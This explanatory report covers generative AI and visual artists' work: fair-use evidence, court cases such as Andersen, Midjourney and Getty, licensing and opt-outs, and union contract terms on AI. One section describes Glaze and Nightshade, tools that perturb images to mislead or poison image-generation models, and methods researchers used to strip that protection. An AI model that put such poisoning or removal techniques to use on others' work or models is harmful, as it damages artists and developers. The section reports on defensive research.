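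The evidence on artists' work is only partly relevant to the legal question of dilution, which concerns the market for the copied pictures rather than the jobs of people who make pictures. If a games company dismisses an animator and generates the animation instead, the animator loses a salary, but the pictures in the training set may be worth as much as before. Sales data from a stock library are therefore more useful to a court than layoff figures.

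### How each side can use the stock-image study

Artists can cite the 28 per cent fall in sales of human-made images on the stock site. Goldberg and Lam connect the fall to fair use, writing that their results lend some support to concerns about the value of original work. They also warn that less human-made art could eventually mean less new material for training.

Developers can cite the 82 per cent rise in total sales and the higher average quality. Goldberg and Lam add that generated pictures differ in substance from the originals, which helps a developer on the first factor. But the rise in total sales doesn't rebut the claim of an artist whose own sales fell, because the fourth factor concerns the market for the original. The rise is better evidence of public benefit, which courts can also consider.

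Both sides can use the newer finding that human creators moved into niches. AI developers can argue that AI-generated and human-made pictures compete less than they first appear to. Artists can reply that people don't usually abandon their best-selling subjects by choice.

The study can't show how much of the loss came from unlicensed training, which is a serious gap for a court. If a generator trained only on licensed pictures would have reduced human-made sales by 20 per cent, for example, unlicensed training would account for 8 of the 28 percentage points lost. Nobody has compared the effects of licensed and unlicensed training on these sales. The site also offered its own generator, so some of the competing pictures may have come from a model it controlled.

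Zhang and colleagues' study of Chinese character commissions seems more favorable to developers, and they even advise artists to embrace generative AI. But the growth they found came mainly from cheap personal orders.

Goldberg and Lam conclude that the evidence may support some compensation for owners whose work trained the models, though they did not work out whether society gains or loses overall. They told Waikar that the evidence does not support a ban. This reading is sensible because compensation would address the artists' losses without removing the buyers' gains, as a ban would.

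### What US courts have decided so far

No US court has yet ruled at trial or on appeal on whether training an image generator is fair use. The best-known rulings concern text:

| Case | Result | Limits for artists |
|---|---|---|
| Authors v. Anthropic, June 2025 | Training was fair use, but keeping pirated books was not | The authors did not claim that the system's output copied their books |
| Authors v. Meta, June 2025 | Training was fair use | The authors gave little evidence of market dilution |
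| Anthropic settlement, approved July 2026 | $1.5 billion for owners of pirated books | A settlement sets no precedent |
| Thomson Reuters v. ROSS, September 2026 | Copying was not fair use | ROSS's tool generated no new text |

*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) is the only appeal ruling among them. The US Third Circuit appeals court found that ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal search service, and used Westlaw's material for a very similar purpose. Some law firms had switched from one to the other. ROSS's tool only returned passages from existing judgments, and the court noted that it was not generative AI.

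Both sides have tried to influence how broadly courts apply the ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. Like ROSS's tool, an image generator competes with copyright owners for customers, but unlike that tool, it makes something new. As The Rio Times explains in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026), the larger question about AI training is still open. The ruling doesn't bind the California courts hearing the main artists' cases.

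In October 2026 the image companies Midjourney and Runway asked to file briefs supporting OpenAI and Microsoft in suits by authors and news publishers in New York, while groups of law professors and AI start-ups sided with the publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Amicus briefs pile up on summary judgment in the OpenAI cases* (2026).

### The artists' suit against image generators

In January 2023, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists filed *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the first copyright class action against image-generation companies. Copyright claims remain against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. The artists are also suing Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the US trade mark law, which covers false endorsement. They say that Midjourney promoted its ability to imitate named artists, so these claims could address the use of artists' names even though copyright doesn't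 protect style.

The case has moved slowly. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the judge will consider on 29 September 2027 whether the artists can sue as a class and whether either side should win without a trial. There is no trial date. Expert witnesses must file their opening reports by 8 December 2026, and any evidence of market harm would probably appear there.

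If the schedule holds, the hearing will take place more than five years after Stable Diffusion's release. An illustrator who lost clients in 2023 can't wait that long for compensation, and some of the evidence will concern models that few people still use.

A 3D artist in Los Angeles accused Meta of removing copyright information from art that it used to train AI. A judge dismissed the proposed class action but allowed the artist to try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.

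### The studios' suits

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed that September. Their case is easier to explain to a judge than the artists' case, because the complaints show recognisable characters, such as Darth Vader and Bart Simpson, in Midjourney's output. The studios can therefore claim that both the images and the training infringe their copyright. The three studios also sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo.

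Midjourney relies on fair use. In September 2026 a magistrate judge approved the terms under which the company must give the studios' lawyers all the image and video data used to train versions 4 to 8 and its video model. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026), someone at Midjourney must swear that nothing has been left out. Independent artists could rarely afford to examine that much material.

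Midjourney also wants to cut the claim that it is liable for its users' infringement. It relies on a March 2026 Supreme Court ruling that limited such liability for internet providers. The studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against companies that deliberately promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*.

Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the studios to produce some information about their own use of AI but rejected broader requests. Midjourney asked for more, including work on storyboards and ideas that audiences never see. It argues that if the studios train on unlicensed art themselves, the practice is customary in the industry. These documents could show far more about the replacement of artists' work than the studios' press statements do, but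 much of it may stay confidential.

The studios in *Midjourney* may not be fighting for artists. Their lead lawyer says they want Midjourney to stop copying their films and shows, but don't want to stop AI or close the company's business (Сизов, 2026). If the studios win, they could be free to license the same characters to an AI company on better terms.

### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty, which licenses stock and news photographs, sued Stability AI in London over the training of Stable Diffusion. It dropped the training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, the one main copyright question left was whether the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country.

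On 4 November 2025, the High Court ruled in Getty Images v Stability AI that the Stable Diffusion model was not an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it, because it doesn't store them. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim, over generated images that carried its watermarks. Developers who train abroad could therefore offer such a model in the UK without being liable there for the copying done in training.

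The judge let Getty appeal, saying the point could have far-reaching consequences for AI models and software (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is 'damp squib'*). The case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Even if Getty wins, the appeal won't settle whether training in the UK is legal, because the High Court never decided that question.

Hersey (2025) reports in *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* that each side in the UK case had spent more than £7 million by December 2025. Few illustrators could afford such a claim. Getty has also moved its US claim from Delaware to Northern California, where the location of the training should be less of an obstacle.

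### Policy in the US, UK and EU

The US Copyright Office published a draft of its report on training in May 2025. The Office concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not, and that commercial use of huge collections to make competing works goes beyond the established limits of fair use, especially where the developer obtained the collections illegally. It accepted dilution as a form of market harm and rejected the comparison with human learning, partly because people keep only imperfect impressions of what they see. The report is closer to the artists' position than either California ruling, but courts don't have to follow it.

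UK copyright law has an exception for non-commercial research but none for commercial training. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception that would let developers train on published work unless the copyright owner opted out. Of those who answered the consultation's online survey, 88 per cent wanted the law to require a licence in every case and 3 per cent backed the government's plan. The survey is poor evidence of public opinion because people with a stake in the subject chose to respond. Ministers have since retreated from the proposal.

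The EU already has an opt-out. Its 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data analysis unless the owner has reserved that right. For online works, the reservation must be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary can help an artist guess whether a website is in the data, but it doesn't list every picture.

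European courts disagree about whether a model contains copies. A week after the High Court rejected that idea in Getty's case, a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this counted as copying. Mills & Reeve notes that OpenAI planned to appeal. An adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Both cases concern output that closely repeats a text, so neither helps much with a new picture in a familiar style.

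### Licences and opt-outs

Some companies already train their models on pictures they have a right to use. Adobe says it built its Firefly image model on its stock library, openly licensed work and material out of copyright. But a licensed library can include images generated by models that were trained on unlicensed work. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5 per cent of Firefly's training images were AI-generated, some of them with Midjourney.

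Stock libraries already pay their contributors, which gives them an obvious way to share the money from AI training. They normally pay the creator 15 to 40 per cent of each licence fee, and Shutterstock set up a Contributor Fund for people whose pictures helped to train OpenAI's software, according to *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (2023). But contributors had uploaded their pictures under terms written before anyone expected this use, so being paid didn't necessarily mean they had consented to it.

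A collective licence could cover artists who don't use a stock library. One organisation would license many artists' work, collect the fees and divide them. The Copyright Office suggested extended collective licensing as a possible answer where ordinary licensing fails. Under this system, the organisation also represents artists who never joined, unless they opt out. Music societies license songs to radio stations in a similar way, but a station can list the songs it played. An image model has no record of which pictures influenced a result, so the organisation would have to divide the money by a cruder measure, such as the number of pictures. Counting pictures would reward people who upload thousands of near-identical photographs.

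Opt-outs involve no payment and require artists to exclude their own work. The usual method is a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a website that automated programs shouldn't copy, though programs can ignore it. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), researchers at the University of California San Diego and the University of Chicago surveyed 203 professional artists and found that most had never heard of the file. More than three-quarters of the artists' websites they examined were on hosting services that didn't let the owner edit it.

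Even if an artist opts out, someone else may post a copy of the picture on a site with no opt-out, and a picture's influence is hard to remove from a model already trained on it. An opt-out may also fail because machines can't read it. In Hamburg, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, the group behind the image list, for copying a photograph from a stock site whose terms barred automated copying. He lost, and the appeal court held that the written ban was not readable by machines in 2021, when LAION made its copy. An opt-in system would put the burden on developers instead, but would probably give them far fewer pictures.

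### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists can also alter their pictures so that they are less useful for training. Glaze, which Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago released in 2023, makes small changes that a person can barely see but that make a model misread the style. In simplified form, the software looks for a change δ that minimises

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(s(x))‖²

while keeping δ below a limit on visible change. Here x is the artist's picture, s(x) is the same picture redrawn in a different style, and Φ is the part of an image model that turns a picture into numbers. To the model, a charcoal portrait may then look like an oil painting by someone else, so a user who fine-tunes on the altered pictures gets the wrong style.

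Nightshade goes further by altering pictures to damage models trained on them. A model might process an altered picture of a dog as a cat, and so learn to associate the word "dog" with cats. The same group reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt Stable Diffusion XL's output for one subject. This works because even a huge training set may contain relatively few pictures of any particular subject.

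In the developers' own tests, Glaze prevented imitation more than 92 per cent of the time under ordinary conditions. But independent researchers Hönig, Rando and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) that simple steps, such as adding noise and then enlarging the picture with standard software, were enough to make imitation possible again. In 2025 another independent team presented LightShed, which detected pictures altered with Nightshade 99.98 per cent of the time and could remove much of the protection.

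Artists are at a lasting disadvantage because a picture keeps the protection it had when it was posted, while someone who wants to copy it can wait for a better way to remove that protection. Glaze may still deter a casual imitator who doesn't bother to remove it, and it requires little more than computing time and leaves only a slight visible texture. But it isn't reliable enough to justify posting work that an artist would otherwise keep private.

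### Whether consent and payment would protect jobs

A generator trained entirely on licensed pictures can still replace an artist. In the worked example of artists' hours, the system saved a net 48 hours per asset. At the US median wage for effects artists and animators, about $49 an hour, that saves the studio roughly $2,350. If licence fees added $100 per asset, the studio would still save about $2,250. It would have a reason to go back to working by hand only if fees took almost the whole saving.

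Royalties would also depend on the pictures artists had already made. An illustrator who starts work in 2030 will have no pictures in today's training sets but will face the same competition. Payment for training is therefore better seen as compensation for past work than as protection for future jobs.

A right to refuse could have more effect if enough people used it. Developers have relied on billions of pictures, and mass refusal might weaken their models for some subjects and styles. But one artist's refusal makes almost no difference, and developers can pay those who accept. Stock libraries already hold hundreds of millions of pictures under contract.

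Many professional artists couldn't refuse to let their work be used for training, because they don't own it. Under US law, an employer normally owns the copyright in work that staff produce for their jobs, and freelancers often sign over their rights. Mengert told Baio that clients such as Disney owned many of the pictures in the model that imitated her, so she could not have given permission if the user had asked. A rule requiring the owner's consent would leave the decision about those pictures to the clients.

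Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick*, agreed in September 2024 to let Runway train a model on its film and television library. Its vice-chair, Michael Burns, expected the model to save the company millions of dollars. Lionsgate had consented as the owner, but the artists who worked on those films could still lose future work to the model. TheWrap reported a year later that the library had proved too small, which suggests that requiring consent limits what even a large studio can do alone. However, studios could pool their libraries or adapt a general model with their own films.

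Another copyright rule may protect more jobs than a training royalty would. The US Copyright Office won't register works made purely by AI, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to that position, as Mills reports. A studio that generates its main character without a human author may be unable to stop others from selling copies, which gives it a reason to employ someone to design the character. The rule gives much less protection to jobs making backgrounds or banners that nobody expects to reuse. The Copyright Office also accepts that people can own their creative changes to generated material, so a studio may need only a few hours of an artist's time.

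## Union contracts and organised refusal

In 2023, strikes by writers and actors, partly over AI, shut down Hollywood for a combined 191 days, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. Unions for performers, writers, directors and animators have since negotiated terms on AI. Copyright gives power to the owner of a picture, who is often the employer. A union contract can protect people who don't own what they make, but only when they work for a company that has signed it.

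### Replicas of real performers

SAG-AFTRA, the union for US screen performers, has the most detailed contract terms on AI. They distinguish a digital replica, which imitates a particular performer, from a synthetic performer, which a generative system creates without copying anyone recognisable.

Film and television producers already needed consent for most uses of a performer's digital replica. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists further protections in the contract that runs from July 2026 to June 2030. A replica built from footage of the performer now has the same protection as one built from a body scan. On productions that start filming in July 2027 or later, producers will need consent before using a replica to dub a performance into another language. They also can't use a replica during a strike to do work that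 the performer could refuse.

Producers can still alter a performance digitally without fresh consent if the result stays within what was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". The new contract limits "scripted" to a script the performer received by the last day they performed the scene, so a producer can't rewrite the scene afterwards and count the change as scripted.

Under the 2025 contracts that SAG-AFTRA negotiated with advertisers and agencies, a performer earns 1.5 times the session fee for a performance generated with their digital replica, plus the usual fees for holding and using the commercial. Despite the higher fee, the advertiser may still save money on the crew and studio.

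Video game performers won their contract terms after an 11-month strike, as *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike* reports. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* explains that performers are paid for each line of about ten words generated with their voice replica, so 20,000 generated words would count as about 2,000 lines. Studios must describe the intended use in writing, and usually can't obtain consent for future games when they first hire someone. The agreement excludes conventional software for character animation and rigging, so a studio that uses such software to automate an animator's tasks owes nothing under these rules.

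### One casting decision

SAG-AFTRA members approved the film and television contract in June 2026 with 91.4 per cent of the votes. Turnout was 19.3 per cent, so about 18 per cent of eligible members voted for it. In the contract, producers state that they don't intend to give a human role to a synthetic performer unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production.

Suppose a drama has a lighthouse keeper character who needs five days of filming, including a fall from the tower. An actor would cost $8,000, and the producer could generate the character with AI for $1,000.

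The keeper counts as a synthetic only if he looks like a real performer, resembles nobody identifiable and has no human voice. On the summary's wording, he would fall outside the definition if a producer hired someone to voice him. This leaves a sizeable gap, since the generated characters in *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, for example, have human voices.

If the keeper's voice is generated too, the producer must notify the union, bargain with it and show that the synthetic performer adds "significant additional value". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the two sides did not define this phrase. They could therefore argue about whether a saving of $7,000 qualifies. The danger of the fall to an actor looks like a better reason, but the producer must also show that the synthetic performer adds value compared with a digital replica, and a replica of a paid actor could fall from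 the tower just as well. The producer would have a stronger case if the keeper were an artificial being in the story.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month. If it ends without agreement, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than the actor's fee. That possibility makes a large difference to a producer who is tempted to go ahead anyway:

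| Damages if the union wins | Chance of losing at which the producer breaks even |
|---|---|
| $8,000, the actor's fee | 88% |
| $24,000, three times the fee | 29% |

Legal costs and delay would lower both percentages. For a single small role, the month of talks alone may persuade the producer to hire an actor. A studio that wants 50 such characters stands to save $350,000 and may decide that the saving justifies the talks.

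SAG-AFTRA had been expected to seek a simpler rule that would make producers pay into a fund what an actor would have earned, nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. Studio sources told TheWrap that this was out of the question because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* reports that some union members think the test they got instead is too vague, and that the union can't strike over AI until 2030. Four years is a long time in this field, since the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in nine months.

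### AI in the work itself

The Writers Guild of America (WGA) kept its 2023 terms in the contract it signed in 2026. Studios must tell writers when material the studios give them contains AI output, and can't force writers to use AI tools, according to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract*.

Directors have gone further towards the role the forecast describes. The DGA (2026) renewed its rule that a person must do its members' work, and its new contract gives directors control over AI-generated footage. Studios must also tell directors, while negotiating to hire them, whether and how a project will use AI. Employers will fund a programme to train members in the technology. These terms reserve directing for a person but don't require studios to employ artists to make the footage.

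Animators have much less control over whether they use AI. Under the contract for artists at Walt Disney Animation Studios, the employer may require an artist to use it (The Animation Guild, 2026). The artist can ask for a consultation if the production schedule leaves time for one. Artists who want to use AI on their own initiative need the employer's consent.

The Animation Guild's main contract with the studios gives artists no right to opt out of using AI and no way to stop studios from training AI on their work, according to *The Animation Guild Unveils New Contract Terms*. The Los Angeles Times' *Animation Guild ratifies contract with Hollywood studios despite AI concerns* (2024) reports that three members of the negotiating committee opposed the contract over AI. The guild's board unanimously supported it and called it the union's strongest contract in a decade, in a statement published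 by Animation Magazine (2024). Members got pay rises of 7, 4 and 3.5 per cent over three years. The contract expires on 31 July 2027, so animators can renegotiate its AI terms almost three years before actors can renegotiate theirs.

The union for workers at the animation company Titmouse describes their terms as in line with the Animation Guild's. *AI Protections Summary* lists advance written notice when a job will require generative AI, and a consultation where the artist can propose another way to do the task. Using AI doesn't reduce an artist's pay or credit. If it displaces members or changes their duties, a clause on technological change provides protections such as company-paid training.

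Titmouse also can't require artists to write prompts that would displace other members. A clause like this is aimed at situations like the one at King, where level designers said they had built and trained the tools that would replace them. It would be hard to apply, though, because an artist who writes one prompt for a background rarely knows whether a colleague will lose a job because of it six months later.

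### Training on past work

The contracts differ most in what they require before anyone trains a model on members' work.

| Contract | Runs until | What the employer must do before training |
|---|---|---|
| Performers, commercials | Spring 2028 | Obtain consent |
| Performers, film and television | June 2030 | Give notice of certain licences and discuss them |
| Writers | May 2030 | Give notice of licences and discuss them on request |
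| Directors | June 2030 | Give notice of licences and bargain over any pay |
| Animation Guild | July 2027 | No right for artists to prevent it |

Only the commercials contracts give performers a veto over AI training. SAG-AFTRA's *Members vote 96.90% to 3.10% to approve the Commercials Contracts* (2025) describes a ban on training generative systems on members' performances without their consent.

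In film and television, SAG-AFTRA's right to notice applies only when a producer sells a licence to an unaffiliated company that is training a commercial system for public use. This clause doesn't require a studio to tell the union when it trains its own model or, apparently, when it orders a private one, as Lionsgate did from Runway.

The WGA can ask to discuss payment for writers when a studio licenses their scripts, but the studio doesn't have to pay. RedShark News suggests that the guild gave up stronger AI terms in exchange for money it urgently needed, since the same deal brought at least $321 million in extra contributions to its health fund. Directors secured similar notice, and the studios agreed to bargain over any pay that may be due, according to *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*. A studio that negotiates seriously meets that obligation even if it refuses to pay.

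The studios told the unions that they were not yet earning significant income from licensing to AI companies and did not want to negotiate over hypothetical deals. They had a recent example in Disney's planned partnership with OpenAI, which collapsed when OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora. The argument is reasonable, but a union that waits for the income to appear will be bargaining over models already trained on its members' work.

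### How few visual artists have a contract

Of the 378 artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed, 38 per cent (137) worked in an industry with organised labour, and only 12 per cent (43) were union members. Fifty-seven per cent felt that generative AI had weakened artists' individual bargaining power, and 26 per cent thought it had weakened unions. The question about unions also went to artists whose field has no union.

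Freelancers are the hardest group for union contracts to cover. Most US effects artists and animators are freelancers, and US antitrust law generally stops self-employed people from setting prices together.

Effects crews for Marvel, Walt Disney Pictures and the *Avatar* films unionised in 2023 and approved their first contracts two years later. Marvel and Disney share one agreement and *Avatar* has its own, according to Gizmodo's *VFX Workers for Marvel and Disney Ratify First Union Contract*. IATSE's announcement included members' comments on health care, pay and protection against outsourcing, but did not mention AI. These crews work for the studios and productions, but outside vendors do most rotoscoping, modelling and compositing, so a union that covers only the client's staff can't decide how a vendor in Mumbai uses AI.

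In games, the first AI terms in US union contracts mainly protect testers. At ZeniMax, the Microsoft subsidiary behind *The Elder Scrolls*, 376 workers won a commitment to "human-centered" AI and six principles for its use, according to CODE-CWA's *ZeniMax Workers United-CWA Collective Bargaining*. The union there represents quality assurance staff, according to the CWA. NABET-CWA's *Nothing Stops a Blizzard* reports that more than 60 testers at Blizzard, another Microsoft studio, later approved a contract with rules on AI. Testers have good reason to want such rules, since Rod Humble already has AI agents test games. Artists at the same companies can at most use these contracts as a model for their own.

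### The European manifesto

Game unions from Britain, Ireland, France, Spain, Germany and Italy met in Manchester in November 2026 and published a joint manifesto against generative AI that month. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *Video Game Union Manifesto Calls On Consumers* (2026) lists the six unions. A year earlier, after a meeting in Paris, European game unions had demanded freedom from "the imposition of automated content creation" in STJV's *One industry, one fight*.

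The IWGB Game Workers manifesto, *On Generative AI Usage in the Games Industry* (2026), covers finished assets as well as early concept art and reference material that players never see. It argues that AI can empower workers only if each worker is free to decide whether and how to use it. If an employer makes the tools optional but sets deadlines that only AI users can meet, workers don't have that choice. A third of artists told Jiang and colleagues that turnaround times had shortened, and they may recognise this situation.

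Its argument about human checking is weaker. The unions write that careful checking takes time, which "negates the promise" of automation, so employers skip it. In the worked example of artists' hours, checking and correction took 12 hours and the system saved 60. Correction would have to take five times as long to cancel the saving. Employers may well skip the checks, but they could do so to save more money, since the system in this example saves time even with careful checking.

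The unions want developers to avoid generative AI as far as possible and employers to stop forcing people to use it, according to the Japanese trade site GameBusiness.jp. They also want regulation (Kerr 2026, *GenAI does not create, it appropriates*). They ask players to support games made without AI and to "be vocal about disliking GenAI in games" (quoted in Parker 2026, *Video Game Union Manifesto Calls On Consumers*).

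The manifesto is not binding, so its effect depends largely on whether players respond. Larian stopped using AI tools in its concept art after players objected. But players have spent an estimated $660 million on Steam games that disclose AI use. Pressure from players probably works best on studios with a devoted audience and a reputation to protect.

### Bans by conventions and clients

An illustrator who refuses AI alone may lose the job to someone who accepts it. When a convention or client bans AI, the ban applies to all of its artists, so none of them gains an advantage by using it. One digital artist told Jiang and colleagues that most conventions ban AI work from their artist alleys, the areas where artists sell directly to visitors. These bans protect income from prints and commissions, but they don't help a modeller at a games company.

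Clients' rules vary by industry. An illustrator in the same survey said that publishing clients strictly enforced their bans, while advertising clients were more relaxed and used more generated images. Publishers have more reason to be careful, since a book cover represents an author for years. Award bodies can also discourage AI use, as the Academy did when it ruled *Gods Don't Give Gifts* ineligible for the animated feature Oscar.

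All these bans depend on recognising AI work, so artists who never used it may have to prove that.

### The case against limits

Employers can argue that strict rules will drive work to companies, at home or abroad, that haven't signed the contract. If limits on AI keep a production at 100 artist hours instead of 80, union artists gain hours overall as long as fewer than a fifth of productions leave, because 80 productions at 100 hours provide as much work as 100 productions at 80. The risk is greater for effects and animation than for location filming, because artists abroad already do much of the effects and animation work over the internet.

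The 2023 strikes offer some indirect evidence on whether union AI terms would push work abroad. Streaming companies used their international operations to concentrate on production outside the US while the strikes lasted, according to Screen Daily, so they can move work when they have to. However, a strike stops production altogether, while a consultation with an animator might take an hour. The Animation Guild's current AI terms therefore seem very unlikely to send a film abroad, though a rule that preserved a quarter more artist hours might.

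Unions have tried to make it less attractive to move work overseas. The Directors Guild sought coverage for members who work overseas but obtained only further talks and a reminder to producers not to discriminate against them.

European game companies object to new laws rather than to particular contracts. Their trade association, Video Games Europe (2026), describes generative systems as creative aids and says new legislation could create market uncertainty. It wants to keep the EU's existing exceptions for AI training. Unlike a union contract, an EU law would apply to every studio in the bloc, so a studio that signed with a union would not be at a disadvantage to its EU competitors. The law would not apply to studios elsewhere.

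### Enforcing the terms

A union has to discover a breach before it can file a grievance, the formal complaint that may lead to arbitration. The video game agreement makes breaches involving replicas fairly easy to discover. Within 90 days of a game's release, the employer must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the performer's pay, and the union can compare the report with the game.

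Training is much harder to monitor. Licences between studios and AI companies are private, and a viewer can't tell from a generated picture which films the model was trained on. The unions therefore rely heavily on studios to notify them. Unions could also lose track of replicas when a company sells them, but under the film and television contract the original producer stays responsible unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same duties.

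The Animation Guild's consultation right may be the easiest to evade without breaking the contract. An artist has to ask for the meeting, and may be hoping that the same supervisor will hire them for the next film. The employer can reply that the schedule leaves no time. Consultation doesn't oblige the employer to change its mind, so even if an arbitrator enforced the meeting, the artist could still have to use the tool.

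Performers have a stronger remedy, but arbitrators will have to decide what "significant additional value" means. Crabtree-Ireland thinks this uncertainty deters producers, because they can't know how an arbitrator will rule. The union can't know either, and if it lost an early case over something like the lighthouse keeper, other producers would learn how to pass the test.
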